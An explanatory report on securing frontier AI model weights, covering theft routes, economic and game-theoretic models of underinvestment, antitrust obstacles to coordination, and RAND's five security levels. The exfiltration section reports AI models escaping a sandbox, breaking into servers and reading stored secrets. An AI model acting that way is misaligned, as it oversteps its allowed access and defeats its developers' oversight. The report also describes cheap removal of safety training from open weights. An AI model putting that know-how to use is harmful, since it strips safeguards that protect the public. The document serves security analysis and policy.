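# Government Intervention and the Security of Frontier AI Model Weights

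## What are model weights, and why does their security matter for safety?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of processing units. Each unit takes in numbers from the units before it, combines them and passes on a result. A weight is the strength of the connection between two units. During training, software runs large amounts of text, images or other data through the network, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights encode almost all of the model's capabilities. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

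AI companies have always had a commercial reason to guard their model weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND added a second reason, which is that future models may be dangerous enough that a theft would threaten the public as well as the company. Governments have become involved because of that possibility. Competing companies may spend less on protection than the public would want, and governments have ways to change this.

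### An expensive file that is cheap to copy

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that governments set up after a 2023 summit, puts the cost of developing a leading AI system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. For two older models, RAND cited training costs of $78 million (OpenAI's GPT-4) and nearly $200 million (Google's Gemini Ultra). The money pays for data, skilled staff and, above all, computation, which for GPT-4 would have taken a single graphics processor thousands of years. The result is a file of several terabytes, small enough to fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Copying it leaves the original untouched, so the owner may not notice.

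According to RAND, someone who steals a model's weights skips the training and needs only two other things to use the model. The first is the computing power to run it, which in 2024 cost less than half a US cent for about every 750 words. That price assumes access to specialised chips, which would be hard for an amateur to get but not for a state. The second is the architecture, the layout of the network before training starts. Many engineers know the architecture and one of them could leak it from memory, or a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

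The weights are easier to protect than the architecture, which is partly why RAND concentrated on them. A transfer of several terabytes is large enough for a monitoring system to detect, and most staff who use a model never need to read the whole weight file. But customers expect the model to always be online, so a developer cannot simply put it on a machine with no network connection.

### Closed models, open models and their safeguards

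The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model through a service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Closed models differ in how much access they allow. Bengio and colleagues cite Midjourney, an image generator that people could reach only through its own application, and GPT-5, which customers could adapt with extra training without holding the weights. Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight. People often call such models "open source", though that term properly implies more, including the release of the training code.

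The difference matters for safety because someone who has the weights can avoid or remove the developer's safeguards. Some safeguards are part of the developer's service, such as filters that screen requests and answers, staff who watch for abuse, and the power to close an account. These don't apply to a stolen copy run on other machines. Other safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, but more training can undo them. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) describes how researchers at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Llama 2 was not a very capable model, but the method requires little beyond the weights, and Ladish saw no reason to think that the usual safety training would be harder to remove from a more capable one.

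Some newer techniques make safeguards harder to remove. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering harmful material out of the training data resisted this sort of tampering ten times better than defences that developers added afterwards. They also cite OpenAI's report that its open-weight models stayed below the company's threshold for high capability even after being deliberately retrained for harm. But filtering may also remove useful knowledge. A developer that wants its best model to be good at biology or at finding software flaws will therefore be reluctant to filter that model's training data, even though it is the model most worth stealing.

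No one can recall model weights once others have copied them. A website can delete a published file, but copies on private drives remain, and the developer cannot make their holders install a correction. Theft is worse in one respect, because the developer may not know that a copy exists.

### How weights leave a developer

Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's systems. An outsider, an insider or, in principle, the model itself can do it.

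Outsiders have many ways to try to steal model weights. RAND listed 38 attack methods, in nine categories ranging from password guessing to armed break-ins, and found real-world precedents for the great majority. Some methods are cheap. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device sells for $180. Attacks can also succeed without great technical skill. Ladish recounted how Lapsus$, a loosely organised group of young hackers, got into the chip designer Nvidia in 2022 by deceiving people, and stole source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords.

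Insiders are already past many of these defences. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about a good deal, especially what the most capable states can do, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Insider and outsider theft also overlap, because a foreign intelligence service can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired.

Whether any of this has happened to a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time) depends on whether leaks count. RAND pointed to one clear leak and arguably a second. The first was a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023, and the other was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Both can be true if a leak by someone who had permission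 to hold the file is not a theft. But the lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none took place. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Ladish expected that states had already stolen weights.

Until recently, exfiltration by the model itself was only a thought experiment. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and within days OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets (International Business Times, *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules*, 2026). In a separate case,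 OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it got out of its sandbox, the sealed environment for testing, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Reading secrets and running code on other people's servers is different from copying weights, but a model that can do these things has many of the skills needed to copy weights, and it starts out inside the developer's network.

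Developers can also choose to publish their weights. This is legal and often useful, because it lets poorer institutions study and adapt models they could never afford to train. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Chinese developers in particular have embraced the practice. Security measures cannot protect weights that the developer gives away. They also do little to prevent distillation, in which a rival copies some of a closed model's abilities by training its own model on the closed model's answers, without obtaining the weights.

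### The argument from security to restraint

The safety case for protecting weights, as distinct from the commercial one, runs as follows.

1. Some AI models will have abilities that could do great harm if people could use them without limits.
2. A careful developer that builds such a model can delay it, restrict who uses it, or never release it.
3. If someone steals the weights, the thief can use the model without those limits, whatever the developer decided.
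4. Therefore a developer's caution counts only so far as its weights are secure.

The first step is a prediction, but many people in the industry now share it. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models during 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, describes staff who think some of their employers' unreleased models are too powerful ever to release.

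There is recent evidence for the second step as well. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in November 2026 that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how closely its behavior matches what its developers intend. Delaying training is a stronger form of restraint than withholding a finished model, because nobody can steal weights that do not exist yet. It is also costly, and a six-week delay is fairly short.

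The argument depends mostly on the third step. The obvious danger is misuse, such as a criminal group using an unrestricted model to break into computers. Ladish raised another danger, which applies even if the thief means no particular harm. Developers plan to handle a powerful model they do not fully trust by monitoring it closely, limiting what it may do, and expanding its role slowly. Someone who stole the model because they felt they were falling behind is unlikely to take these precautions, and may well train it further instead. Bengio and colleagues add that thieves would be free of the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give companies a reason to act responsibly.

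The step overstates things a little, because a state that steals a valuable model has strong reasons to keep it to itself. If it does, the theft adds one holder, perhaps a reckless one, rather than millions. How much the developer's restraint still matters depends on who the thief is and how well the thief guards the copy.

There is also a large omission. Another developer may build the same thing. Suppose that a company means to hold back a dangerous model for *H* months, that a thief would obtain it after *T* months, and that a rival would build and release something equivalent after *R* months. The time before a less careful party has such a model is then roughly the smallest of the three, min(*H*, *T*, *R*). If *H* is 12 and *R* is 4, better security that moves *T* from 1 month to 4 buys three months of safety, and anything beyond that buys nothing. (This treats the numbers as independent.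 In practice a theft could help the rival along and shorten *R*, in which case security is worth somewhat more.)

Nobody knows these numbers for any particular model, but *R* does not look large. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. If Lifland is right, secure weights are necessary for one developer's caution to have an effect, but far from sufficient.

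### A coordination problem and two public remedies

Weight security may be a coordination problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. Fishing boats that empty a shared lake are an example. Strong protection costs money and slows research, while part of the damage from a theft falls on people outside the company, so a developer that protects its models thoroughly may lose ground to one that does not. Ladish called this a "tragedy of the commons". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues more broadly that commercial incentives can worsen AI risks by driving a "race to the bottom".

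Governments have two main tools. They can fund research on computer security, which would help where the protection developers need doesn't exist yet or costs too much for any one of them to develop. They can also impose standards, so that no developer gains an advantage by spending less on security. These tools address different obstacles. Some companies might protect their weights better if they knew how. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have, and that securing hardware supply chains would probably take years. But research funding does little for a company that knows how to protect its weights and would rather spend its money on something else.

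People were discussing the use of these tools by 2023. RAND published an interim version of its study that year, and Karnofsky (2023), in *How major governments can help with the most important century*, suggested that governments could help with strong security at key AI companies and even enforce it. *Security controls including securing model weights*, by the AI developer Anthropic, similarly recommends regulation that encourages strong cybersecurity practices. In December 2026, former US deputy national security adviser Anne Neuberger told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI and Anthropic could do much more and should have to, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. The newspaper had reported on security reviews that found both companies highly vulnerable to state hackers.

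## Why might competing developers protect their models too little?

A developer has commercial reasons to guard its weights, so it will spend money to protect them even if no law requires it to, but it may not spend enough. Three small calculations show where a shortfall might come from. Their numbers are invented because nobody has good estimates of the real ones, so only the direction of the results means much.

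### Harm that falls on other people

Suppose a developer spends *x* million dollars protecting a model, and the probability of a theft is then *p* = exp(−*x*/100). With no spending, a theft is certain, and each additional $100 million cuts the remaining risk by about 63%. Suppose also that a theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost sales and advantage over its rivals.

The developer wants to minimize its spending plus its expected loss, *x* + 2,000 × exp(−*x*/100). It should keep spending until another dollar reduces its expected loss by only a dollar. That happens when the probability of theft, exp(−*x*/100), falls to 100/2,000, or 5%, which takes about $300 million of spending.

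Theft can also cause external harm, which is damage to people other than the developer, such as victims of cyberattacks that the thief runs with the model. If this harm is $18,000 million, the total loss is $20,000 million, and the same method gives spending of about $530 million and a theft probability of 0.5%. The developer has no financial reason to spend that much, because the extra $230 million would reduce its own expected loss by only $90 million, although it would reduce everyone else's by $810 million.

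More generally, if every *k* million dollars removes 63% of the remaining risk, the developer will accept a theft probability of *k* divided by its own loss. The best probability for society is *k* divided by the total loss. Suppose that government research makes security cheaper and halves *k* to 50. The developer then chooses a risk of 2.5% instead of 5% and spends less, $184 million. But the best risk for society also falls, to 0.25%, so the developer still accepts ten times too much. To close that gap, a government has to require more security or make the developer pay for the harm to others.

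There is a limit to what developers can be made to pay. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that a company cannot pay out more than it has, and so may give too little weight to catastrophes. If the developer in the example would be bankrupt after losing $5,000 million, it will act as though that were the whole loss, spending about $390 million and accepting a 2% risk. That is better than 5% but still four times too high.

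### One careful developer among several

Suppose that five developers have models of similar ability, and that each has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 0.5%, the chance of at least one theft falls only to 19.0%. If all five do so, it falls to 2.5%.

One developer's effort also reduces the joint risk more when the others are careful. The same improvement lowers the joint risk by 4.4 percentage points if the other four developers each have a 0.5% risk, by 3.7 points if they each have a 5% risk, and by only 0.3 points if they each have a 50% risk. A developer whose rivals have very poor security can therefore reasonably say that its own extra spending would do little for the public.

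It is generous to assume that the risks of theft are independent. A thief who would be satisfied with any frontier model will go for the easiest target, in which case a careful developer's extra spending protects only that developer. On the other hand, five models are rarely equally dangerous. If one company is well ahead, its security matters far more than the others', and a rule that applied only to that company would provide most of the benefit.

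### When security costs speed

Security costs money, and it also slows research, for example when researchers must get permission to access the weights or cannot use the software they like. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose strict or lax security. The table gives invented scores for how well each developer does, with A's score first.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 8, 8 | 3, 9 |
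| A is lax | 9, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B is strict, A gets 9 by being lax and 8 by being strict. If B is lax, A gets 5 by being lax and 3 by being strict. A therefore does better by being lax whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both are lax and get 5, when both could have got 8 by being strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If a government imposes a penalty of *f* on lax security, the payoff of 9 falls to 9 − *f* and the payoff of 5 falls to 5 − *f*. Strictness is then the better choice against a strict rival if *f* is above 1, and against a lax rival if *f* is above 2. A penalty above 2 therefore makes strictness the best choice whatever the rival does, so both developers score 8 and neither pays the penalty. With a penalty between 1 and 2, each developer does best by matching the other, so both could end up strict or both lax.

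A developer weighs the penalty by its chance of being caught. If inspectors catch only one lax developer in four, the penalty has to exceed 8 instead of 2. Karpf (2026) similarly argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. Amodei has cited these supervisors as a precedent for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies.

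The game also shows how a company could sincerely ask a government to regulate it, since each developer would rather have 8 under a penalty than 5 without one. (A company might also ask because it expects the rules to hurt its rivals more, and from outside the two requests would look much the same.)

The result depends on how much the extra speed is worth. If a lax developer facing a strict rival scored 7 instead of 9, two strict developers would have no reason to become lax. Both would still become strict only if each trusted the other, but they would need no penalty to stay that way.

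### Two models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful competing teams would be when racing to build a powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. The variable *e* represents the enmity between teams.

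In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The gain and the added risk balance at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team gains by changing its own choice alone. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each picks a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. That chance rises to 80% with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity.

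In the race model, a disaster is the worst possible outcome for the team that causes it, but teams still skimp on safety because each would rather run some risk than let a rival win. So even if developers had to bear the external harm from their own disasters, they might still not be careful enough.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, which they found surprising. For two teams with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. When capabilities are public, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. Frontier developers can judge roughly where they stand from each other's products, and according to Amodei, the American ones are rarely more than a few months apart. Small leads like these are the dangerous case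 in the model.

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, but extra teams make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that situation only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many competitors.

The model assumes a single race with one winner, whose precautions are the only ones that matter. It probably understates the problem for weight security, because a theft from the company in second place could be nearly as harmful as one from the leader. But it may overstate the pressure to neglect precautions, because it assumes the winner takes the entire prize.

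Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, count security as part of "responsible development." They analyze a game like the one in the table, but include what each developer believes about the other. Suppose A believes B will be strict with probability *q*. Without a penalty, being strict is worth 8*q* + 3(1 − *q*) to A, and being lax is worth 9*q* + 5(1 − *q*), which is more for any *q*. With a penalty of 1.5 for being lax, being strict is the better choice when *q* is above one half. Whether a weak rule works can therefore depend on whether companies trust each other to be strict.

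Besides trust, they list four things that favour cooperation:

- a larger gain when everyone is careful
- a smaller loss from being the only careful one
- a smaller gain from being the only careless one
- a worse outcome when nobody is careful

They also compare AI developers with drug companies, which gain a great deal from being early to market but do not race to the bottom on safety. They attribute this to regulation, liability and customers, which already penalize drug companies for most of their failures. They expect these forces to be weaker in AI because customers cannot easily judge how risky a system is, AI companies themselves may not know, and much of the harm falls on third parties.

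Askell and colleagues state their assumptions, which if anything make their conclusion too pessimistic. Their argument requires at least a moderate advantage to being first, but they cite research finding that later entrants to a market often do better. They don't believe companies care only about profit, but they assume so in order to study a bad case. They also model a single round of the game, though companies cooperate more easily when they deal with each other repeatedly.

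Another assumption is too optimistic. In the game, each developer can see what the other does, but in reality it may be unclear whether a company is keeping to an agreement. This is a particular problem for weight security because anyone can examine a rival's products but not its access controls, and a company that publishes the details of its defences helps attackers.

### The case for relying on the companies

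The simplest objection is that developers already have a reason to protect the weights, because they own them. In the first calculation, the developer spent $300 million and prevented 95% of the thefts without any outside pressure. If its own loss were $10 billion of the $20 billion total, it would spend about $460 million and accept a 1% risk, when the ideal is 0.5%. The case for intervention depends on the external harm being several times larger than the private loss, which may not be true of an ordinary commercial model.

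How much a developer loses when its model is stolen depends on who steals it. A criminal group that sells cheap access to the model takes customers from the developer. A foreign intelligence service that keeps the model secret takes few or none, though it may do much more damage with the model. The developer's loss may therefore understate the total harm most when the thief is a state.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, accept that companies have some commercial reason to protect their models, because a catastrophic failure would hurt their reputation and invite regulation. But they argue that competition pushes companies to move fast, and that markets deal badly with national security risks, which fall on everyone. They still recommend voluntary security standards for now, along with measures that would let governments regulate quickly if necessary.

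Amodei offers a more ambitious reply, which he calls the "race to the top". On this view, a company can change what its rivals do by showing that responsible practices are compatible with commercial success. In November 2026, he described how this works in recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he wrote, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

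In the game, a reward for strictness has the same effect as a penalty for laxness. If staff and customers made strictness worth at least 2 points more, whatever the rival did, no law would be needed. This seems most plausible for practices that outsiders can see. A job applicant can find out whether a company publishes its safety tests, but will struggle to compare how well two companies guard their weights. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises a different worry, that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice to get the job and give Anthropic's rivals a false idea of how much recruits care about it.

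Amodei acknowledges that a company has more influence over its rivals when it is in the lead, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, who considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, thinks the influence does not justify the speedup.

### The race to the top in 2026

The events of 2026 provide some evidence on both sides, though most of it concerns the pace of AI development and not security alone. Many people inside the companies believe the competitive pressure is real. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would be needed to pace AI development deliberately.

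Amodei went further in September. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned AI agents might do with greater abilities. His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but Amodei also called on governments to require other frontier companies to match it, which suggests that he did not expect Anthropic's example to be enough.

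The immediate response was better than the game would predict. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised within a day to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). OpenAI was also putting off its stock market listing beyond 2026 while it continued its safety efforts (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). But Mistral and other companies accused their American rivals of using safety to entrench their dominance (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*, 2026).

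Matching a promise about evaluators takes fairly little effort and is very visible, so a race to the top should spread that kind of practice most easily. Giving up speed is a harder test, though Anthropic has given up some. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement in October that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away customers under Chinese control. These choices were costly, but the account is the company's own, and they are evidence about Anthropic more than about its effect on other developers. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead commercially and preparing its own stock market listing when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader has the most to gain from a general agreement that preserves every company's current position.

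The clearest test so far is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. The company did not wait for its rivals, so competition does not rule out restraint. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues in the meantime, and a delay at one company does not stop the others. The estimate comes from a model and could be inaccurate, but the postponement would still be small unless the estimate is too low by a large factor.

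If Anthropic uses the six-week delay to protect its weights better, the improvement lasts after training resumes. As in the five-developer calculation, however, this does not protect the other companies' weights. Amodei still defends the race to the top but no longer relies on it, and in the same essay he proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of development. By then, the White House had advocated outside evaluators across the industry in an accord that was not backed by any new law.

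### Why rivals cannot simply agree

Even if both developers in the game would be better off strict, antitrust law makes it difficult for them to sign a contract requiring it. The law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less. Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support.

In the United States, the main provision is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. They condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. An agreement to limit output is a leading example, and a joint promise to stop developing and releasing models looks a lot like one.

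A safety defence may be weak even where a court is willing to hear it. An engineers' association once argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good, which leaves no room to argue that it is too dangerous for a particular industry. Felstead thinks judges might treat AI more charitably, since the possible harms are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders, but a company's lawyers could not rely on that.

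The legal risk also grows as an agreement gains the features that make it effective. A company that decides on its own to pause runs little risk, because it has made no agreement. If each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who can order a pause, the arrangement is harder to defend. A formal pact with verification and consequences for cheating carries the most risk, because those terms are also proof that the companies agreed.

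Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's company) and Google in September, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The case may well fail, because a company can favour a slowdown without agreeing to one with its competitors. But a company that loses an antitrust suit pays three times the damage, and the prospect of years in court can discourage even legal cooperation.

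Some people think the companies exaggerate this problem. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). ABC News reported that Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption before working on safety. They are right that any company is free to be careful on its own. But in the game, a company that is careful alone scores 3 while its lax rival scores 9, and an agreement is meant to prevent that outcome.

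Sacks prefers product liability to government approval of models. Mowshowitz replies that liability is vital but not enough on its own, and quotes Amodei making a similar point. The bankruptcy example supports Mowshowitz and Amodei on catastrophic harm. Liability would work better for damage that a company could afford to pay for.

Antitrust law is probably less of an obstacle to an agreement on weight security than to an agreement to pause. A common minimum standard for guarding weights does not limit what anyone may sell, so a court would more likely apply the rule of reason. The companies would still have to be careful about enforcement, because if strict security slows research, a plaintiff could describe a binding security pact as an agreement to slow down. Sharing information about attackers should be easier to permit, and Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July for a narrow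 exemption covering it (Mills 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Governments could reduce the antitrust uncertainty without taking part themselves. According to Constantin, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. An earlier article in Lawfare proposed that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission state in official guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The two agencies have since opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. But such guidance would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The European Union has fewer options because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

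Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, but unlikely in the near term. A company that stops development because the law requires it is not conspiring with its competitors, and the same applies to a law requiring strict security. Such a law could also add the penalty that a voluntary agreement lacks, though it would only partly reach foreign developers. Askell and colleagues note that the nuclear power industry's own inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's voluntary programme. They suggest this may be because a government regulator works with the nuclear body and can monitor its programme and punish companies that fall short.

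## How secure are model weights now, and how secure would they need to be?

People usually describe the security of model weights on a scale that RAND proposed in 2024. It runs from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the most determined efforts of the most capable states. Outside estimates from 2024 and 2025 put most frontier developers at about SL2 or SL3. Newer evidence is thin, but it suggests that states could still steal weights from at least some leading companies. AI models have also become much better at breaking into computer networks, so protection that was adequate in 2024 may not be adequate now.

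### How RAND built the scale

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their money, skill, staff and existing access. The classes range from hobbyists to a leading state that makes one operation a top priority and may spend years and up to $1 billion on it. Of the 32 experts who helped, 14 worked at frontier AI companies and six were government specialists in information security.

RAND listed 38 attack methods in nine categories. It included a method if there was evidence of successful use, if several experts vouched for secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented on it judged it new but likely. Four of the categories are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing that system, for example by finding a less secure copy of the weights. The other five are attacks specific to AI, indirect access such as eavesdropping,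 physical entry, tampering with suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people.

The experts scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5, assuming that the victim was an average technology company with only basic protection. RAND used the scores to decide which defences belong at which level. For example, eight of the methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes but more than 1 for at least one of the two stronger classes, so a company needs to defend against those eight only if it is worried about states as well as criminals.

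These scores are informed opinions, which RAND describes as a "center of mass" of the experts' answers, not a true average. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than strong ones. RAND also says its lists of defences are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a claim that a company is "at SL3" is usually a judgment rather than the result of an inspection.

### The five levels

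| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Typical defences |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme |
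| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights while in use, a ban on unauthorised devices |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, mathematical checks of key hardware |

Each level includes the defences of the levels below it. Most of SL1 and SL2 is good practice for any company, and the experts largely agreed on what those levels should include. But SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. SL3 covers insiders and also outsiders who may have unexpected access, because someone who steals an employee's account can do much the same things as the employee.

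At SL4, RAND requires hardware protection at the most important points because it no longer trusts software alone there. The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. To see why, using invented numbers, suppose a criminal group gets past any one layer 10% of the time. It would then get past two layers 1% of the time. Holding a state to the same 1% takes four layers if it gets past each one 32% of the time, and eight if it gets past each one 56% of the time. This works only if the layers are independent, which they would not be if one administrator controlled all eight and could defeat them together.

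The experts argued heatedly about limits on the rate at which data can leave. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would do little and would hinder legitimate work. Their usefulness may depend largely on which connection the developer limits. If a weight file is 3 terabytes and a link carries at most 10 gigabytes a day, copying the file takes 300 days. That limit could work well for a link that only researchers use. But a service that sends customers 100 billion words a day sends about 600 gigabytes, so the whole file would fit into five days of normal traffic. On that link, the developer would also have to check what is going out or limit each account separately.

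### Why SL5 takes years and probably a government

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". One difficulty is that developers have to keep their models online for customers, and RAND did not think off-the-shelf products and standard practices could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

Some of the necessary equipment did not exist. Banks and other companies use hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that can use a secret key without revealing it. RAND recommended developing a similar device for AI that would hold the weights and give out only the model's answers. The experts also strongly favoured confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a chip is working on it, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for use in production. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, Brundage reported in *Why I'm Not a Security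 Doomer* that the available versions still could not handle production-size models.

RAND avoided measures that would require new scientific discoveries, so the obstacles are mostly engineering, money and time. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish drew on RAND's interim work to say that the research might take up to five years. He guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of a company's total AI budget, but said this estimate was not well calibrated. If it is even roughly right, few companies would pay that much without outside pressure.

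RAND expected that a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach SL5. That level calls for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive secrets, and for staff who know how the best state hackers operate. Most people with that experience have worked for a government. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force of about 40 people working towards SL5, also argued that, unlike the lower levels, SL5 requires industry and government to build a solution together.

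But AI companies could not simply copy the government's methods. Thiergart said that US security clearances take too long, that many essential technical staff are not citizens, and that strict limits on access to information would reduce productivity too much. There is also no time to move the whole supply chain to the United States. A developer would need other protections to make up for these weaknesses, and some have yet to be invented.

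### How much security is enough?

RAND's levels describe what a set of defences is likely to achieve, but they don't specify how much security a particular model needs. One reasonable test, roughly the goal Brundage proposes, is whether stealing the model would cost more than making another one. Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost about $1 billion. No state would spend that much to steal a model it could train for $100 million. But Brundage expected training runs to cost more than Stuxnet soon, if they did not already, and a theft that expensive could then pay for itself.

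The comparison probably understates the risk. RAND warns that one more operation costs a state much less than its full price suggests, because states reuse their hacking tools. Theft also saves time, so a state that is several months behind its rivals, or cannot buy enough chips, might pay far more to catch up at once than training would cost.

Ladish concluded that the leading companies need SL5, because it is realistic to expect the most capable states to make them a high priority. That seems right for a model that would give a state a large military or economic advantage. Security below SL5 may still be useful, though. *Implications of the AI security gap* (2025) argues that a company's security level matters even if the company could not withstand a top state operation.

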